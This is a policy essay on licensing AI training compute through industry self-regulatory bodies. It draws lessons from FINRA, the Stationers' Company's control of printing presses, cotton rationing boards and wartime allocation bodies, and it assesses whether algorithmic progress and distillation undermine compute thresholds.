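# Licensing Training Compute and Other Scarce Inputs Through Industry Self-Regulatory Bodies

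## What an input licence run by an industry body is

An input licence is permission that a person or firm must hold before obtaining or using something its work depends on. It is separate from permission to sell the finished product. Governments can issue these licences themselves or delegate the task to a body that the trade runs and pays for. Trade bodies have controlled printing presses, cotton, airport slots and internet addresses. The newest candidate for such control is the computing power that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to train their most capable models.

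Input licensing suits a chokepoint input, which is one that an activity requires and few suppliers control. Whoever controls such an input can control the activity without having to regulate each participant.

### Licence, approval, notice or tax

Suppose a fireworks workshop needs black powder, and two mills supply the whole country. Under an input licence, the mills may sell only to a workshop with a permit, so whoever issues the permits can refuse before anybody has built a rocket. Under a product approval, the workshop can buy as much powder as it likes, but it must put each new rocket through a test before shops may stock it. A duty to notify is lighter. The workshop only has to tell the fire brigade how much powder it has bought, so the brigade learns where to look but cannot refuse anything. A tax on powder makes every rocket more expensive but doesn't stop any workshop that can pay.

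An input licence applies before the product is made, and it is rather blunt. An office that issues permits for firework powder sees little beyond the buyer and the quantity, though the same powder goes into garden sparklers and professional display shells. An inspector who tests finished rockets knows far more about each one, but he can't prevent an explosion while they are being made, and he never sees rockets the owner makes for private use. Anyone who wants to control AI faces the same choice between licensing inputs and testing products. A body that decides who may train models would do quite a different job from one that tests models before release, even if both use computing power as a yardstick.

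### Too little of it, or too dangerous

Governments license some inputs because the inputs are scarce rather than dangerous. A busy airport, for example, can handle a limited number of landings in an hour. The issuer only has to decide how to divide them among airlines. One common method is grandfathering, which divides an input according to how much each firm used in the past.

Danger is a separate reason to license an input. A permit office would refuse to let an arsonist buy explosive powder even if the mills had plenty to spare. When danger is the concern, the issuer needs to know who the applicant is and what he plans to do with the input, and the size of the stock hardly matters.

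People discuss training compute, the computing work that goes into making a model, mainly for this second reason, rather than out of concern that computing power is going to the wrong firms in the wrong proportions. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues for an industry regulator that would target the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act on their own. The regulator he proposes would test models rather than license compute.

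Scarcity returns, though, once the issuer limits the total quantity. Suppose the permit office decides that only 100 tonnes of powder a year can safely leave the mills, but respectable workshops want 150. The office, which set out to keep powder from arsonists, now has to ration it among honest tradesmen. Refusing particular buyers does not have this effect. Something similar happened with AI chips under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a security measure that included allocation limits for whole tiers of countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Commerce Department announced the end of those limits in May 2025 and formally removed them in November 2026.

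The shift matters a good deal in choosing who issues the licence. When a trade body screens out dangerous strangers, its members' interests may align with the public's. But once it has to divide a fixed amount, every tonne it grants to one member leaves less for other members and for outsiders, who have no vote.

### Training compute in plain words

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers. In a training run, a large group of chips processes an enormous amount of text or other data. The software makes the model predict a piece of the data, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next prediction is a little better. It repeats this for weeks or months.

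Each step consists of additions and multiplications. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually refers to speed, in operations per second.

Thomas would bring developers under his proposed body at 10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach that total, and 50,000 such chips working together would take about 58 days. A run of that size therefore requires a great many chips in one place or in closely linked places, which a firm has to own or rent.

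A compute provider is a firm that owns data centres and supplies computing power to AI developers or to its own AI division. The customers of most interest are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty or licence requirement applies to them.

The US government already runs an input licence on computing power. Under a Commerce Department rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026), and linked data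 centres count as one. This measures how fast the chips can work, so a customer can cross the threshold without starting a training run. Shipments to five further countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil, also generally need a licence, but if the recipient's headquarters are in the United States, the exporter only has to file monthly reports.

### One rule and one penalty at FINRA

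In that scheme a government agency issues the licences. The usual example of how a trade body could do this work is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and served as the model for several industry bodies proposed for AI in 2026. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry's members. It is also a supervised SRO, because its supervisor, a government agency called the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can approve, change or overturn its rules and penalties.

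Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC oversees FINRA, which oversees its member firms. Firms have no real choice about joining, because they must register with FINRA before they can do securities business with the investing public.

Even a small fee change goes through this chain. On January 1, 2025, FINRA raised the fee it charges brokers for reviewing their advertisements. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA's board must approve any fee change. FINRA then files the change with the SEC, which publishes the filing on its website and in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, for public comment. Member firms must pay the new fee even if they opposed it.

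SROs also submit their rules of conduct to the SEC, on one of two tracks. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as it is published, and for 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale revision takes effect only after public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Thomas notes that the SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it oversees, though it seldom rewrites a rule.

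If FINRA's examiners visit a broker and suspect that it has cheated its customers, FINRA can investigate and bring a case. People from other member firms can be among the adjudicators in certain disciplinary matters. If the case succeeds, the broker may have to pay a fine or compensate customers, or it may be suspended or permanently barred. It can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

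Expulsion tests this arrangement because a broker that loses its membership generally loses its business. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through an expedited process. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage of the case that FINRA likely could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The supervisor may therefore have to review the most severe penalty before it takes effect.

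FINRA rarely expels or suspends firms. In 2025 it expelled one firm and suspended four, while it barred 187 individuals and suspended 235. Those counts alone don't show whether the firms behaved well or FINRA was lenient.

### Members, money and seats

FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025 by its own count, and close to 640,000 brokers and other representatives worked under its rules. An AI body would be far smaller, and Thomas guesses that it would have perhaps a dozen members.

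Members pay for nearly all of FINRA's work. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $1,663 million, after $150 million in rebates to member firms. About 60 percent came from regulatory fees, 23 percent from charges for particular services, such as registrations and qualifying exams, and 17 percent from contract work, including surveillance for stock exchanges. The largest regulatory fees depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating revenue for 2026 at $1,623 million, excluding FINRA's subsidiaries. The budget also excludes fines, so FINRA can meet it without imposing any. This removes one incentive to impose them, but critics still see a conflict of interest because FINRA can spend the fines it collects.

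After the July 2026 elections, FINRA lists 22 board seats, with 11 for the public, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Public governors now hold exactly half the seats, down from 12 of 23 in September 2024. Thomas still gave the old figures of 12 public and 10 industry governors in July 2026. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or an SRO. Member firms elect only seven of the ten industry governors, in separate votes for small, mid-size and large firms. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from names put forward by its nominating committee.

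### What each side gets

Congress gives a private body something close to the force of law in exchange for expertise, speed and industry funding. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which an industry body could afford but no civil-service scale allows. The body can also revise a technical rule faster than Congress can pass a law.

Members pay the body to discipline them, and in return they get a say in rules that also bind their rivals. A frontier developer that delays a model for extra safety tests loses customers to one that does not. If both must run the tests, neither falls behind the other by being cautious, and if the statute protects them, they can agree on the tests without fear of an antitrust suit. Thomas rests most of his case on this argument, and it is a strong one. But members can also use their say in the rules to hurt rivals. And because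 an SRO has the firms it regulates on its board from the start, it is at risk of capture, which means serving those firms instead of the public.

The terms also tend to change over time. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". By 1975 Congress had seen enough gaps in the exchanges' performance to give the SEC much wider powers over their rules and penalties. The Cato Institute takes this as a warning for AI. It argues that loose supervision leaves public power in private hands, while tight supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. US law pushes towards tight supervision. The private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, limits how far Congress may hand government power to private parties. Antitrust law's active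 supervision test depends on whether the state actually reviews the decisions of a body of market participants.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory equip an ordinary agency to do the same work, with industry funding, market salaries and quicker procedures, but says it never has. That is too strong as a claim about each feature, since the federal agency that supervises national banks is funded by fees from those banks. He may still be right that no agency has been given all three. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) raise a harder objection in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that FINRA functions only because it builds on nearly a century of securities law, which it enforces alongside its own rules. Frontier AI has no comparable body of federal law, so an AI version would start without that foundation.

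FINRA membership allows a firm to be in the securities business at all, whereas an input licence governs one thing a business needs. For an industry body to run such a licence for AI, Congress would have to forbid compute providers from supplying more than a set amount of computing power to any developer without a licence. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would write the licence conditions and decide on applications. The SRO's supervisor would approve the conditions and hear appeals, with a final appeal to the courts.

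No industry body appears to license training compute anywhere. As of early December 2026, no report of one had surfaced, though most of the coverage is American. The "FINRA for AI" was still a proposal, and in most versions the body would test models and use compute only to decide who has to join. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters would license AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), but she has not yet introduced it as a bill.

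## Presses, cotton and raw materials under trade bodies, 1557–1945

Trade bodies have controlled the inputs of several other industries, in one case for more than a century. English governments relied on a London guild to police printing presses, with interruptions, until 1695. In the twentieth century, boards drawn from the cotton trade oversaw British and American mills, and two wartime governments let businessmen allocate raw materials to their own industries.

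### The Stationers' Company and the printing press

A printer needed a press, built by a joiner and a smith, and metal type, cast letter by letter by a founder. Paper and ink were easy to buy, but presses and type came from a few specialist craftsmen, and a press was heavy and hard to hide. This made presses and type good chokepoints.

The Company of Stationers, a guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers dating from 1403, policed the presses. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave it a royal charter, after which nobody could print anything for sale in England without belonging to the Company or holding a separate grant from the Crown. *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) notes that this was unusual, because London custom generally let a member of one guild work in another guild's trade. The Company then required its members to get permission for each title from its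 officers, the Master and Wardens, and to enter the title in a register. Entry gave the member the sole right to print the book, with no time limit. In December 1557 the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without permission.

The charter settled who could print but did not limit the number of presses. A 1586 decree of the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and senior judges, set the first limit. It required owners to register every press with the Company and banned presses outside London, except at the two universities. An extract alongside the *Proclamation against Erroneous Books* gives owners ten days to report a press or face losing it and spending twelve months in prison. Owners also had to keep each press in an open place where the Company's searchers could reach it.

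The 1586 Star Chamber decree stopped the number of presses from growing without setting a fixed limit (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*). Presses less than six months old had to stand idle until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London judged that the number of printers had fallen far enough. Owners of older presses carried on as before, a form of grandfathering.

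A second decree, in 1637, limited the number of master printers, presses and type founders. The text, which the lawyer John Rushworth preserved in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, named twenty master printers, besides those who worked for the King and the universities. Each could keep two presses, or three if he had served as the Company's Master or Upper Warden, so the twenty could legally run between 40 and 60 presses. The decree allowed only four founders to cast type.

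The decree lapsed when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of it. In the preamble, Parliament openly made the case for input control, arguing that the surest way to stop seditious books was by "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses" (*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, British History Online). Deazley (2008) writes in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* that the Act dropped the rules on type founders, but section 10 of the Act still allows only four of them.

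#### From the smith's forge to the printed book

In 1663, a London smith who took an order for the iron parts of a press had to tell the Company who the customer was before starting work. The joiner who made the frame, the founder who cast the type, anyone who imported or bought type, and the landlord who let a room for printing had the same duty to report. Anyone who failed to do so forfeited £5, half of which went to whoever brought the lawsuit.

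The rules were stricter for the customer. He could not become a master printer until deaths and departures had reduced their number to twenty, and then only if the Archbishop or the Bishop chose him to fill a vacancy. He had to give a bond of £300 that he would print only licensed books. Each book then needed a licence from an official, such as a judge for a law book or a bishop for a work of divinity, and an entry in the Company's register. Wardens who had reason to suspect unlicensed printing could take a constable and search a printer's house or shop at any hour.

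In modern terms, press makers had a duty to notify and printers needed an input licence. The Company received the notices, kept the register and carried out searches, while the bishops decided who could run a press. From 1662 the Company shared the searches with the King's messengers, and neither could enter a peer's house without a special royal warrant.

The limits left skilled men without work. Both the 1637 decree and the 1662 Act blamed secret printing partly on unemployment among journeymen, the trained printers who worked for wages. The decree required a master to hire a journeyman whom the wardens brought to him, even if he did not need the man.

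#### How the Company bought off John Wolfe

A few members were profiting from monopolies well before the caps arrived. The Crown also granted individual patents, each of which gave one person the sole right to print a title or a whole class of books. In 1577 London had close to 200 printers, but no more than ten stationers held the patents on the profitable books, from Bibles and law books to almanacs and school primers. Francis Flower, who was not a printer, held the patent on the Latin grammar and rented it out for £100 a year.

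John Wolfe led the revolt of the printers without patents. He had trained as a printer but belonged to the Fishmongers' Company. He printed other men's books, claiming that anyone could lawfully print any lawful book, whatever the Queen commanded, and in 1582 he went to prison for it. The next year searchers found five presses at his premises, two of them in a secret vault.

The Privy Council, the Queen's closest advisers, sent a commission to investigate the dispute. In July 1583 the commission upheld the patents but got their owners to make concessions. Wolfe "acknowledged his error", and in return the Company admitted him and gave him a share in the patent on the ABC and the catechism. In January 1584 the patent holders drew up a list of titles for the benefit of the Company's poorer members. By 1587 Wolfe was the Company's beadle, an officer who hunted illegal presses, and in 1588 he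 led a raid on the printer Robert Waldegrave, an old ally.

The Company gave up little in the settlement. The leader of the opposition now had a stake in the monopoly, which stayed in place. Early in 1586 another printer, Robert Bourne, told the Star Chamber that the patents left men like him little to print but ballads and toys, and he asked for a trial of their legality under the common law. He never got one, and four months later the 1586 decree confirmed the Queen's right to grant the patents.

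#### Censorship in exchange for monopoly

In a petition of May 1586, the patent holders told the Privy Council that nobody would pay an author if a rival could copy the book for nothing. They also appealed to the Queen's fears, warning that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, "whereas if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". Deazley sees this as the first time the stationers presented themselves as guardians of the press.

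The Crown could not watch every workshop in London, but it could deal with one guild whose members had their own reasons to find hidden presses, since those presses also printed pirated copies of their books. The Company, in turn, wanted the state to punish people who broke its commercial rules, and the 1586 decree provided for this. A developer that wanted to restrict frontier training to a few established firms could make the same argument about "known men" today, and might well believe it.

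Deazley leans towards the view that the stationers sought their 1557 charter for ordinary business reasons, as they had when they first petitioned for one in 1542, and the evidence supports him. They seem to have offered censorship in return for their monopoly only later, once the monopoly was under attack. Historians have often dated this exchange to the charter itself, whose preamble complains of seditious and heretical books, but there was little censorship in those years. Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books in 1558, and the Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559 with its Catholic wording intact. Of about 1,600 titles entered in the register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty carried a recorded licence from an official.

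By 1637 the trade was gaining more from the arrangement than the state was. The historian Joseph Loewenstein, quoted in Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008), judged that all but two of the decree's new provisions served the London stationers' monopolies. The decree made registration with the Stationers' Company compulsory, where the state had previously only encouraged it.

#### Eighteen reasons for letting the law die

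Parliament passed the Licensing Act for two years, kept renewing it until 1679, let it lapse, and revived it in 1685. In February 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it. The House of Lords put it back into the renewal bill, and on 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for striking it out. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* reproduces all eighteen.

The first reason on the list was that the Act had failed. It set no new penalty for seditious books, which the ordinary law already covered, but punished people severely for trade offences that did the state no harm. Most of the other reasons described what happened when members of a trade controlled a procedure, and little on the list concerned free speech. A stationer had to be present when customs officers opened imported books, but the Act set no deadline for him to turn up, so the importer could go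 bankrupt while his stock rotted on the quay. Stationers could enter other people's work in the register as their own or their friends'. They held the patents on most of the classical authors and could keep out better foreign editions, so scholars paid high prices for books full of mistakes. The Act set no limit on what a licenser could charge.

Two of the objections apply almost unchanged to computing power. The Commons complained that a smith could be fined £5 for not telling the Company what a customer wanted iron for, even though he might not know. A compute provider that rents out chips may likewise not know what its customers use them for. The Commons also objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, so it could have covered very different books under another king. A licence condition against "dangerous" training would have the same defect unless someone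 defined the danger.

These arguments were made in a political dispute and are not a neutral assessment of the Company. Edward Clarke, who presented them, was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, and they follow much of what Locke had written against the Act the year before. Locke, a scholar who bought many books, called the stationers "lazy" and "ignorant". Roger L'Estrange, the government's chief press censor from 1663, also criticized the stationers. He wanted stricter control and thought they could not be relied on to provide it. The criticism deserves some weight because both the censor and his critics distrusted the Company. On 18 April the Lords gave way, and the Act expired in May.

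### The Cotton Control Board, 1917–1919

Lancashire's cotton mills depended on imported fibre, much of it American, and by 1917 submarine attacks and a shortage of ships had cut the supply. If each mill had bought what it could, the richest would have run at full speed while others closed. The Cotton Control Board rationed raw cotton largely by licensing the share of its machinery that each mill could run. The spindles that twist cotton into yarn were easier to track than bales because they stayed on the mill floor, where an inspector could count them.

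The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, set up the Cotton Control Board in June 1917. Employers and trade union leaders both sat on it, so workers who stood to lose wages had a say in how many machines would stop. The Control Board also charged mills a levy and used the money to pay workers left idle by its limits on machinery.

As a simplified example of such a levy, suppose two mills have 100,000 spindles each, but there is only enough cotton to run 120,000 in total. The board lets each mill run half of its spindles free of charge and licenses one of them to run another 20,000 at a penny per spindle per week. That mill pays 20,000 pence a week into a fund, or about £83 at the old 240 pence to the pound. If the out-of-work wage is £1 a week, the fund can support 83 people who worked the idle machines. The busier mill still gains from the scarcity of yarn, but part of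 its gain goes to workers who lost their jobs because of the shortage.

The parliamentary record *HC Deb 15 May 1918 vol 106 cc402-4* (Hansard, 1918) puts the number of unemployed cotton workers at about 47,000 and the levy fund at a little over £1 million, or roughly £21 per worker. The fund had to support more than 47,000 people, however, because workers took turns staying at home for a few days under a rota and drew the out-of-work wage while they did.

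The rota spread the loss thinly and kept skilled workers attached to their mills. A mill that sends each spinner home for one week in three can return to full production once cotton arrives. If it sacks a third of them instead, it may never get them back. The speaker in the Commons credited the fund with doing much to relieve distress in Lancashire, but this was friendly testimony from the middle of the war, and it does not show whether large mills did better than small ones when the Board set the limits.

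Once the war ended and ships could carry cotton again, the Board had little left to ration. It withdrew its restrictions and closed in 1919. Some people in the trade wanted to keep it, but they did not succeed.

### The American cotton code of 1933

During the Depression, American mills had plenty of cotton but too many machines, and mills that ran day and night made more cloth than they could sell at a profit. The industry chose to ration the number of hours a week that a mill could run its spindles and looms.

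The power to do so came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933. A trade could draft a "code of fair competition", which bound every firm in the trade once President Franklin Roosevelt approved it. According to the International Labour Office's *National Industrial Recovery Act*, Congress passed the law for only two years and limited a separate power to license businesses to one year. Roosevelt never used the licensing power.

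Cotton textiles got the first code. It limited each mill to two shifts of 40 hours each, so a machine could run for at most 80 hours a week. According to a July 1933 news report, *Complete Regulation of American Industries* (Papers Past), the code also ended child labour and set a 40-hour working week and minimum weekly wages of $13 in the North and $12 in the South.

An industry committee ran the code and applied to Washington whenever it wanted a change. Roosevelt approved the code on 9 July on condition that his approval would end after four months unless he renewed it. *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933) records that by 16 July the industry had asked him to drop that condition and had accepted others. *Modifications of the Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* shows that the committee applied for further changes on 23 August. The *Amendment to Code of Fair Competition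 for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1935), dated 31 January, was the thirteenth, so the government had approved about one amendment every six weeks, the kind of speed people hope to get from an industry body.

Limits on hours alone would not have held output down for long, because a mill could have bought more machines and run them all for 80 hours. So a mill also needed a certificate to install spindles or looms, unless they replaced old ones. The industry's committee reviewed each application and advised the federal administrator, who decided. The certificate was an input licence in the full sense, and the process let established mills advise on whether a rival should be allowed to grow.

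The committee did not always get its way. In the autumn of 1933 the government refused the industry a further exemption from the hours limit for yarns and fabrics used in tyres, according to the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition*. But limits generally became tighter. The fourth volume lists an order limiting machine hours in the industry. By early 1934 there were separate restrictions for carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods, according to the fifth volume, and the limit was becoming a way to match each product's output to its sales.

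The same limit also affected mills differently. A mill that had run its machines for 110 hours a week lost 27 percent of its machine time, while one that had run them for 50 hours lost none and could even expand. Workers lost pay when the machines stopped, since the American code had no levy to compensate them. Shorter hours at the same hourly rate were one of the grievances behind the great textile strike of September 1934.

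The scheme ended on 27 May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the whole system of codes in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. One reason was that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power with too few limits. The Act was due to expire less than three weeks later.

#### Machine hours and training compute

An hours limit resembles a compute limit because both restrict what a stock of machines can do. The two quantities even have the same form:

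- Cloth produced = number of machines × output of each machine per hour × hours run
- Training compute = number of chips × useful operations of each chip per second × seconds run

The cotton code limited only running time, the last term on the right, and the certificates for new machinery were an attempt to limit the first, the number of machines. A developer with 50,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. If a rule let the chips run for only 80 hours a week, the same training run would take about four months, but the developer could finish as early as before by buying another 55,000 chips. A developer could not avoid a compute threshold this way, because the threshold counts the product of all three terms and more or faster chips would only reach it sooner.

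The limit on mill hours had a different purpose from a safety limit on compute. The industry wanted less cloth on the market, so every hour of machine time mattered equally, whichever mill it came from. A safety limit on compute concerns how much goes into a single model. Ten developers that each use a tenth of 10^26 FLOP on separate models use as much compute in total as one developer that reaches the threshold, but none of them has trained a model with that much compute. The mills' allowance also reset every Monday, whereas training compute adds up over the whole run. A weekly limit on chips would therefore slow a developer down without limiting how much compute it could eventually put into a model.

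Cheating also has different consequences in cotton and AI. If a mill secretly ran its looms for an extra night, its competitors lost some sales and the market price fell slightly, and they could tolerate a fair amount of that. If the danger in AI lies in the most capable model, a single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of the licence, even if every other developer obeyed.

### Raw materials in two war economies

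The United States had already tried another form of trade control during the First World War. Steel, copper and chemicals were in short supply, and the War Industries Board decided which orders suppliers should fill first. It divided the work among commodity sections, one for each material or group of materials, and businessmen from the trade headed many of them. The government paid some of these men a token dollar a year while their old firms went on paying them. Each section dealt with a committee that the trade itself had chosen, so people from the same industry often represented both the government and the trade.

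The sections told the Board what a plant could make and who needed the output, and the Board used that advice to assign priority ratings to orders. The Board also helped set prices, which had to be high enough to keep the least efficient plants in production and so gave the efficient ones very large profits. President Woodrow Wilson closed the Board at the end of 1918, soon after the armistice.

Japan went further in the Second World War. Under a 1941 ordinance, the government set up compulsory control associations, generally one for each major industry, which allocated raw materials and production quotas to their member firms. Each association's president had wide powers over the members and usually came from one of the largest firms. The army and navy kept their own supply channels, so the associations never controlled all of their industries' supplies. In 1943 the government created a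 munitions ministry to take more direct charge of production, and after the war the Allied occupation had the associations dissolved.

Both governments had a practical reason to use these men. An official dividing steel plate among shipyards needs to know which mill can roll what thickness and how fast, and in wartime the people who know this already work for the steel firms. A body that licensed training compute would draw on a similarly small pool of engineers. Anyone who suspected an allocator of favouring his old employer had to rely on other people from the same trade to check his figures, though his background alone doesn't prove favouritism.

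### Why Lancashire was different

All of these schemes relied on the state for enforcement and on the trade for knowledge. They also tended to start from what firms already had. The 1586 decree spared the older presses, the Cotton Control Board licensed a share of each mill's existing spindles, and the American code required a certificate only for additional machinery. This made the limits easier for members to accept. It also put more of the burden on anyone who wanted to enter the trade or grow quickly, even if no member was corrupt.

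The Cotton Control Board differed from the other bodies in how it treated the people its restrictions hurt. Its union members represented the workers who would lose their jobs, and the levy gave those workers an income. London's poorer printers had no similar representation in the Company, and the patent holders gave up a few titles for their relief only after the printers had broken the law. Journeymen had a right to a job only if their master had work for them. The American mill workers of 1934 were in a position closer to that of the printers than to that of the Lancashire mill workers.

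The levy may also have given mills less reason to argue for tight limits. A stationer with a patent gained from every limit on printing, because scarcity raised the price of his books and he kept all of the increase. A mill that had to pay to run extra machinery kept less of what it gained from a tight limit. This is an inference from how a levy works, since the surviving speech in the Commons covers relief but not the mills' motives. It would be worth testing in any scheme that rations compute among competing developers.

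The two bodies also existed for different reasons. The Cotton Control Board dealt with a shortage that would visibly end when the ships came back, whereas the Stationers' controls dealt with dangerous books, and no government could name a day when that danger was over. An expiry date did not solve this problem by itself. The Licensing Act had one from the start, but Parliament renewed it repeatedly, and it was in force for 27 of the next 33 years. A compute licence would be closer to the printers' case, because most proposals to control training compute are based on danger. The law that created the licensing body would therefore have to specify what evidence would justify ending its powers.

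## Testing whether training compute can be licensed

Printing presses made a good chokepoint and paper did not. An input has to pass four tests before a licence on it can control an activity:

- Need: the activity cannot go ahead without the input.
- Supply: only a few parties make or sell it.
- Measurement: an outsider can tell how much of it a user has used.
- Exclusion: an applicant who fails to get a licence cannot get the input some other way.

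Black powder for fireworks passes all four tests until someone learns to make it at home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, attributes much the same properties to computing power. It describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government before a large training run, and compute providers would check the notice before supplying the chips. It adds that this could grow into a licensing system, and considers it technically feasible. But a licensing law may take years to enact and has to work for years afterwards, so its designer also needs to know how long compute will keep passing the tests.

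### From a large run to a dangerous model

The case for licensing compute is a short argument:

1. A model with dangerous capabilities requires a large training run.
2. A large training run requires chips that few organisations can obtain.
3. A licence on large training runs will therefore catch models with dangerous capabilities.

Most objections concern the first premise, which has some historical support. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, a far weaker model from four years earlier. He suggests that regulators might eventually approve each frontier run in advance, which would be an input licence. He also admits that his case would fail if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to train across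 scattered sites.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets two similar conditions. Training advanced models must require large clusters that somebody monitors, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analyses a scheme that would ban training above the threshold rather than license it, but licensing depends on the same two conditions.

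*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats large training runs as a proxy for dangerous ones, because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write a rule against dangerous training itself. This proxy can miss some dangerous systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly in general.

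The first premise is most plausible for the first developer to reach a capability. Later developers already know that it can be done, and they can use better methods, outputs from the first developer's model, or a published model of similar strength. A licence meant to keep a capability from people who would misuse it has to stop later developers too.

### The same model for less compute

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 / *g*^2 in two years. At a threefold yearly gain that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above a licensing threshold of 10^25. At a sixfold gain it is about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and at a sixtyfold gain it is about 2.8 × 10^22.

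Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 to 60. The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then related a model's ability *C* to its training compute *F*:

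*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared larger and smaller models within Meta model families trained to the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But only three families had enough data. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of about four, and LLaMA 3.1 gives about twenty. The whole range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

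The high figure measures something slightly different, the yearly fall in the compute a follower needs to match what a leader has already done. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, fits a line through those that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. This measure is more relevant to a licence, since followers are the people it has to stop.

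It is also the shakier one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and sometimes give absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The researcher's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The 60-fold estimate is also tentative, and its author expects perhaps 20-fold over the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

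Small clusters may gain less from algorithmic progress than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at different sizes and found that the advantage of the new designs grew with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress could amount to only a 20-fold gain, against 22,000-fold in the 2024 paper. This would help a licensing body, since hidden clusters tend to be small. But the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and a run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP isn't small by that standard.

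### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also train a weak model to imitate a strong one's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI's researcher cites, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's ability using 3 percent of the compute.

Uren (2026) reports in a Lawfare newsletter that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of doing this in February 2026. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign so far, which it said had run from 22 April to 5 June. All three accusers have a commercial interest in the matter. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation but said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

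The think tank CNAS (2026) gives a technical reason to expect a gap: a stronger base model gains more from later training because it can solve harder practice problems and learn from them. Someone who copies answers therefore still needs a good base model, and must either download one or use compute to train one.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Improving a finished base model takes little training compute. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on selected examples, typically uses less than 1 percent of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also improve a model's answers without any more training compute by letting it work longer on each question. Existing legal thresholds all count only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

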